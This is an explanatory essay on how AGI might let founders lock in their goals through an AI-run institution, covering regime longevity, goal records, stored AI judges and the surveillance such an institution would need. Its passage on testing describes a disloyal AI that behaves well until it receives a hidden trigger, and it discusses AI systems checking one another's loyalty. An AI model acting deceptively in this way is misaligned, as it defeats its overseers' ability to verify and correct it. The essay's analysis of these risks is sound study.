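Founders who gained control of the world, by force or by treaty, would still have to keep it. They would grow old, and their successors might have different goals. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI could let founders solve this problem by entrusting their goals to an AI-run institution. They think such an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it began with uncontested military and economic power.

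Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI-run institution that keeps its founders' goals is feasible, but say much less about whether anyone would create one. The AI would have to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but would not have to be superintelligent. It would also have to pursue its designers' goals reliably, which they acknowledge nobody yet knows how to ensure.

### What ended earlier regimes

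Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have not lasted, and explain how AGI might remove each.

| Source of instability | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years. | A world government would have no foreign enemies. |
| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese policy changed after Stalin and Mao died. | AI systems don't age, and AI might find ways to stop people ageing. |
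| Technical and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. | A dominant institution could stay far ahead of any group that gained from an invention. |
| Rebellion | Soldiers stage a coup, or let one succeed. | Loyal AI could replace the soldiers and outnumber any rebels. |

AGI alone would not prevent foreign intervention. The argument assumes that most of the world's powers have already set up the institution together, or that one power has beaten the rest. Finnveden and colleagues add that a world government has only recently become technically possible, so we can infer little from the absence of one.

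Longer lives might also matter less than the table suggests. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, presumably because most dictators lose power in some other way first. A ruler who did not age but depended on human generals could still fall to a coup, so replacing the generals with AI would probably prolong his rule more than curing old age would.

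Inventions can change a society's values even if its government survives. Farming, for example, brought people into larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy. Inventions would stop changing values once people or AI had invented every important technology. They might stop sooner if one coalition became so strong that no invention could help a weak group overtake it.

### Succession and rival states

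The economist Bryan Caplan studied succession and foreign influence in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake how people think and live, while merely authoritarian ones are mostly content to stay in power. The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, but Caplan thinks this was largely due to bad luck or bad management. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. It became milder when new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth.

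These leaders had risen through the party while privately doubting its methods. Caplan thinks their doubts came partly from seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then miss foreign inventions and fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

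A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma, because it would have no freer neighbours to tempt its officials or overtake it. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admitted that these numbers involved guesswork, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only one observation.

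Statistics on autocracies seem at first to contradict him about succession. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of cases. ScienceBlog reports that the figure was 43 per cent after coups, civil wars and other kinds of exit. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that there were coups within the year after 6 per cent of deaths in office, compared with 32 per cent of other exits.

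Part of this difference arises because rulers who die naturally in office have usually already dealt with their rivals, whereas a coup is a sign that the regime is in trouble. Even so, the result holds in dictatorships built around one person, where one might least expect it. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher puts the survival rate of these regimes at about 80 per cent.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Stalin's and Mao's parties stayed in power after they died, so the statistics count both cases as survival, but Caplan treats them as the main examples of totalitarianism ending. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, finds that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. A country can therefore remain a dictatorship for generations while its rulers and their aims change.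 Founders who cared about specific goals would need more than a government that outlasted them.

Even if a regime is likely to survive any one succession, its chance of surviving several falls quickly. A regime with an 87 per cent chance of surviving each ruler's death would have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving five and a 6 per cent chance of surviving 20. With a new ruler every 25 years, 20 successions would take 500 years.

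Between 1946 and 2009, the longest-lasting autocracies were ruling monarchies and communist regimes. These have either a recognised way of choosing the next ruler or an ideology that gives officials a reason to stay together, although *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2017) points out that single-party regimes have also fallen to palace coups. A reader's comment on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* suggests that successors are often milder because a dictator removes everyone as ruthless as himself. North Korea may have avoided this because its rulers could train their own sons. With an AI successor, a founder could go further and test its loyalty in thousands of simulated crises before giving it any power.

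### Surveillance of the public and of officials

AI already helps governments control protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products, including commercial ones, so repression and technical progress supported each other.

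This is evidence that AI helps a government against street protests, but not that the Chinese regime will last longer, because the regime was not close to falling. Caplan doubted that better surveillance would prolong totalitarian rule. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the danger came from sceptics inside the party whom the police had not identified. He worried more about brain scans that could expose such people, genetic selection for obedience, and drugs that could extend a ruler's life.

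With AGI, a regime could replace sceptical officials with AI systems, an option Caplan did not consider. It would then need to know what goals those systems had, rather than what its officials privately thought.

### Preserving a record of the goals

In the plan that Finnveden and colleagues describe, the founders would first leave a detailed record of what they wanted, such as democratic control of all major decisions, a permanent ban on certain weapons, or reverence for a particular religion. A written constitution would leave many questions open, and later generations couldn't ask the founders about them, just as nobody can now ask the Bible's writers about new technologies. An AI system could instead spend years discussing unusual cases with the founders. If scientists learned to make a working computer copy of a human brain, the founders could also leave copies of themselves to answer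 questions.

Computers can protect such a record from random damage by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose one entry in the record is a yes or a no, and each copy of it has a 0.001 chance of flipping in a given year, independently of the others. At the end of the year, the computer resets any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have flipped:

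3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three would have to flip:

10 × 0.001³ × 0.999² + 5 × 0.001⁴ × 0.999 + 0.001⁵ ≈ 0.00000001

This is about 1 in 100 million. The last column of the table shows what these yearly risks add up to.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in one year | Chance of at least one wrong majority in a million years |
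|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 0.0035% |

Three copies would be more than enough for a human lifetime but not for a million years. A real record would have far more than one entry, but the number of copies needed grows slowly with the number of entries. With 17 copies, a record of a trillion entries would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of any uncorrected error in a million years. More efficient error-correcting codes can be just as reliable with much less storage.

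The calculation depends on the errors being independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a data centre, so the institution would have to spread the copies around the world. Distance would not protect them from a faulty program that compared the copies wrongly everywhere, or from an official with authority to change them all. If the chance of such a failure were 1 in 100,000 each year, one would almost certainly happen within a million years, however many copies there were.

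Majority voting also can't settle how to interpret the record. Suppose the founders wrote that all adults should have an equal vote, and later generations create AI systems that may be conscious. Even with seventeen perfect copies of the rule, it would be unclear whether those systems count as adults.

### Interpreting the goals and carrying them out

Finnveden and colleagues propose answering such questions with an AI judge kept in storage. The institution would start it up exactly as the founders left it, describe the new situation and ask for a ruling. Because the judge would have been switched off in the meantime, experience could not have changed its values.

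But the judge would have to learn about the modern world before it could rule, and what it learned might influence it. So the institution could start several copies of the judge, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue. It could also have a less-informed copy question a better-informed one. If the better-informed copy had come to accept something the other considered plainly forbidden, the institution would treat this as a warning that the better-informed copy's values had drifted.

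The AI systems doing everyday work would need different precautions, because the institution could not reset them every morning. An AI engineer, for example, might need months of experience to design a power station. The institution could reset it between projects, have other systems approve its designs, and regularly test its loyalty. It could also give several systems the same task and follow the majority.

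Majority votes among AI judges would be less reliable than majority votes among copies of a record, because the judges could share the same mistakes. Suppose each of five judges has a 10 per cent chance of misreading a rule. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time. If the same training leads all five to make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Giving the judges different backgrounds would help only if the differences made them less likely to share a mistake.

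Testing has a similar weakness. A disloyal system might behave well until it received a signal that its testers could not produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem too hard for them. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose that testers also examine the system's internal workings for hidden aims. Researchers have so far explained only small parts of AI systems in this way, though much of this work might be automated. The institution would have an advantage over today's developers because it could choose AI that was easy to inspect, even if it was slow and expensive, and forbid anyone else from using something better.

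If some argument or discovery kept confusing the judges, the institution could refuse to consider it. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy and stop all technical progress, so that few new situations arose. Finnveden and colleagues think this would make it fairly easy to preserve values on Earth for millions of years. But an institution that avoided disturbing information might also miss real dangers. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian regimes were afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

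They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of the rest of their argument, and admit they can't identify and rule out every possible cause of drift. Their caution seems right, because the methods mostly consist of AI systems checking one another. Such checks can find a system that has changed, but may not find a flaw that every system had from the start.

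### Stopping disasters and opponents

Once the institution had reliable AI, it would have to protect itself from destruction. Finnveden and colleagues think it would need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might not need to censor opinions, since citizens who hated it would have no way to overthrow it.

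In the most extreme version, one AI system as capable as a person would watch each human being all the time. When they wrote, renting enough computing power for one such system cost roughly $10 an hour:

$10 × 8,760 hours × 8 billion people ≈ $700 trillion a year

That is about seven times world output, so no government could have afforded it. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 7 per cent of world output, or less if AI had made the world much richer. Finnveden and colleagues expect less surveillance to be enough in practice. They are most uncertain about hacking, because an attack that would damage one country today might spread everywhere under a centralised world government.

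Natural disasters would be a small risk for decades but a serious one over longer periods. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending or permanently crippling humanity in a century. If that risk stayed constant for a million years, the chance of at least one such event would be about 63 per cent. An AI-run institution could be much harder to destroy than humanity. Asteroids and volcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, but machines with nuclear power do not need crops, and diseases would not infect them.

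The institution might therefore survive a catastrophe that killed everyone it was supposed to serve. Its goals might or might not still make sense without people, depending on what the founders had written.

### Founders who disagree or change their minds

The founders would have to agree on the goals before they could preserve them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could make agreement easier. Two governments that distrusted each other could jointly design a system with enough military power to hold both to a compromise, much like the AI that enforces the treaty in *AI 2027*.

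Neither side would have to trust the other's promises, but each would have to check the AI for hidden loyalties. The side with weaker engineers might refuse to sign. A government that expected to be stronger in a year would also have a reason to wait.

The founders could begin with a temporary arrangement, perhaps one that keeps the world safe from war for a few decades, and decide on lasting goals later, as they become more certain of what they want. This would give them time to correct mistakes, but also give whoever ran the arrangement time to take it over.

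A harder problem would arise if the founders changed their minds. Suppose five rulers tell the AI to preserve their religion forever, and ten years later four of them lose their faith. If the AI obeys the rulers' new wishes, the goal has lasted only ten years, but if it follows the original instructions, the rulers must submit to the AI. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could never change.

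Rulers could compromise by allowing changes to the goals only by unanimous vote or after a long delay. They could also let the whole population vote to change the goals, while the AI prevented any attempt to seize power by force. Each rule would leave a way to change the goals that somebody might abuse. A ruler who could secretly replace the other rulers with loyal copies would always get a unanimous vote.

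If the founders allowed no changes at all, nobody alive would control the institution after they died, though the founders' goals would continue to influence what it did. It could still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

### Rivals on Earth and in space

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his original discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is still far from confident about it. He also answers Robin Hanson's criticism that competition between societies would continue. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside, and would have to keep changing to defend itself.

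Karnofsky agrees that competition is the source of instability that technology is least likely to remove. He gives three ways it might end anyway:

- The first developer of advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress in a few months and take control of the Earth.
- The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit themselves, perhaps enforceably, to leave one another alone.
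- Settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

The first of these in effect assumes that a singleton forms, which Hanson would dispute. Caplan disputed it too, because he thought modern communications would spread a breakthrough before its owner could use it to rule the world. The second and third could allow lock-in without a singleton, since each power could preserve its own goals inside its own borders.

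If competition did continue, the result might still be predictable. According to Karnofsky, Hanson expects the population to grow until almost everyone has to work constantly to survive. The most productive and aggressive societies would then spread, though nobody would have chosen that outcome.

Settlers who left Earth without permission could return generations later with a fleet. The institution could prevent this by controlling launches, or by sending its own AI-run expeditions first to claim everything within range. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such expeditions could carry exact copies of the founding goals and fixed rules for settling differences when the expeditions met again.

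However, distance would make it harder to interpret the goals consistently. A settlement 50 light years from Earth would wait a century for an answer to a question, so its rulings might slowly diverge from Earth's even if both kept identical records. The fixed rules would work only if both sides still understood them in the same way. Alien civilisations could also disrupt the institution if they were already stronger when it met them, but Finnveden and colleagues expect any such meeting to be billions of years away.

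Karnofsky argues that lock-in becomes more likely with time, as do Finnveden and colleagues. A society that avoids it this century can still choose it in the next, but may never be able to undo that choice. If the chance of permanent lock-in were 0.1 per cent each year, the cumulative chance would reach 63 per cent after 1,000 years. This reasoning assumes that the yearly chance doesn't keep falling. It could keep falling if people deliberately protected diversity and made lock-in ever harder, though a permanent ban on lock-in would itself be a kind of lock-in.

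### Decades or millions of years

To have the same chance of surviving for longer, an institution needs a much lower risk of collapse each year. The table shows the highest constant yearly risk that still gives a 90 per cent chance of surviving the whole period.

| Period | Highest yearly risk of collapse | What the institution would need |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 in 475 | Loyal security forces, and a plan for one or two successions |
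| 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 | No strong rivals, and successors who keep the same goals |
| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million | Almost no drift in AI values, protection from global disasters, and control over who leaves the Earth |

Dictatorships have lasted for decades without AI. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and a ruler with an AI-run army would have fewer people to fear than they did. He would need AI that stayed loyal for the rest of his life, and foreign powers that could not or would not remove him. He would not need perfect records or a stored judge, because he could explain his own wishes.

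No government has lasted anywhere near a million years, so the case that an institution could last that long rests entirely on argument. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and stops changing. To last billions of years, it would have to leave before the expanding sun made the planet uninhabitable, so it would have to allow at least some technical progress. Leaving aside the risk of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could last even a trillion years.

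A ruler who wanted power only for his own lifetime might still build much of what longer-lasting control would require. If AI made wars, inventions and political crises happen 100 times faster, the next 50 years would contain as many of them as 5,000 years do now. To stay in power until he died, he would then need AI that could withstand thousands of years' worth of change at today's pace. Once he had set up the inspections, surveillance and weapons controls, extending the arrangement beyond his death might require little more.
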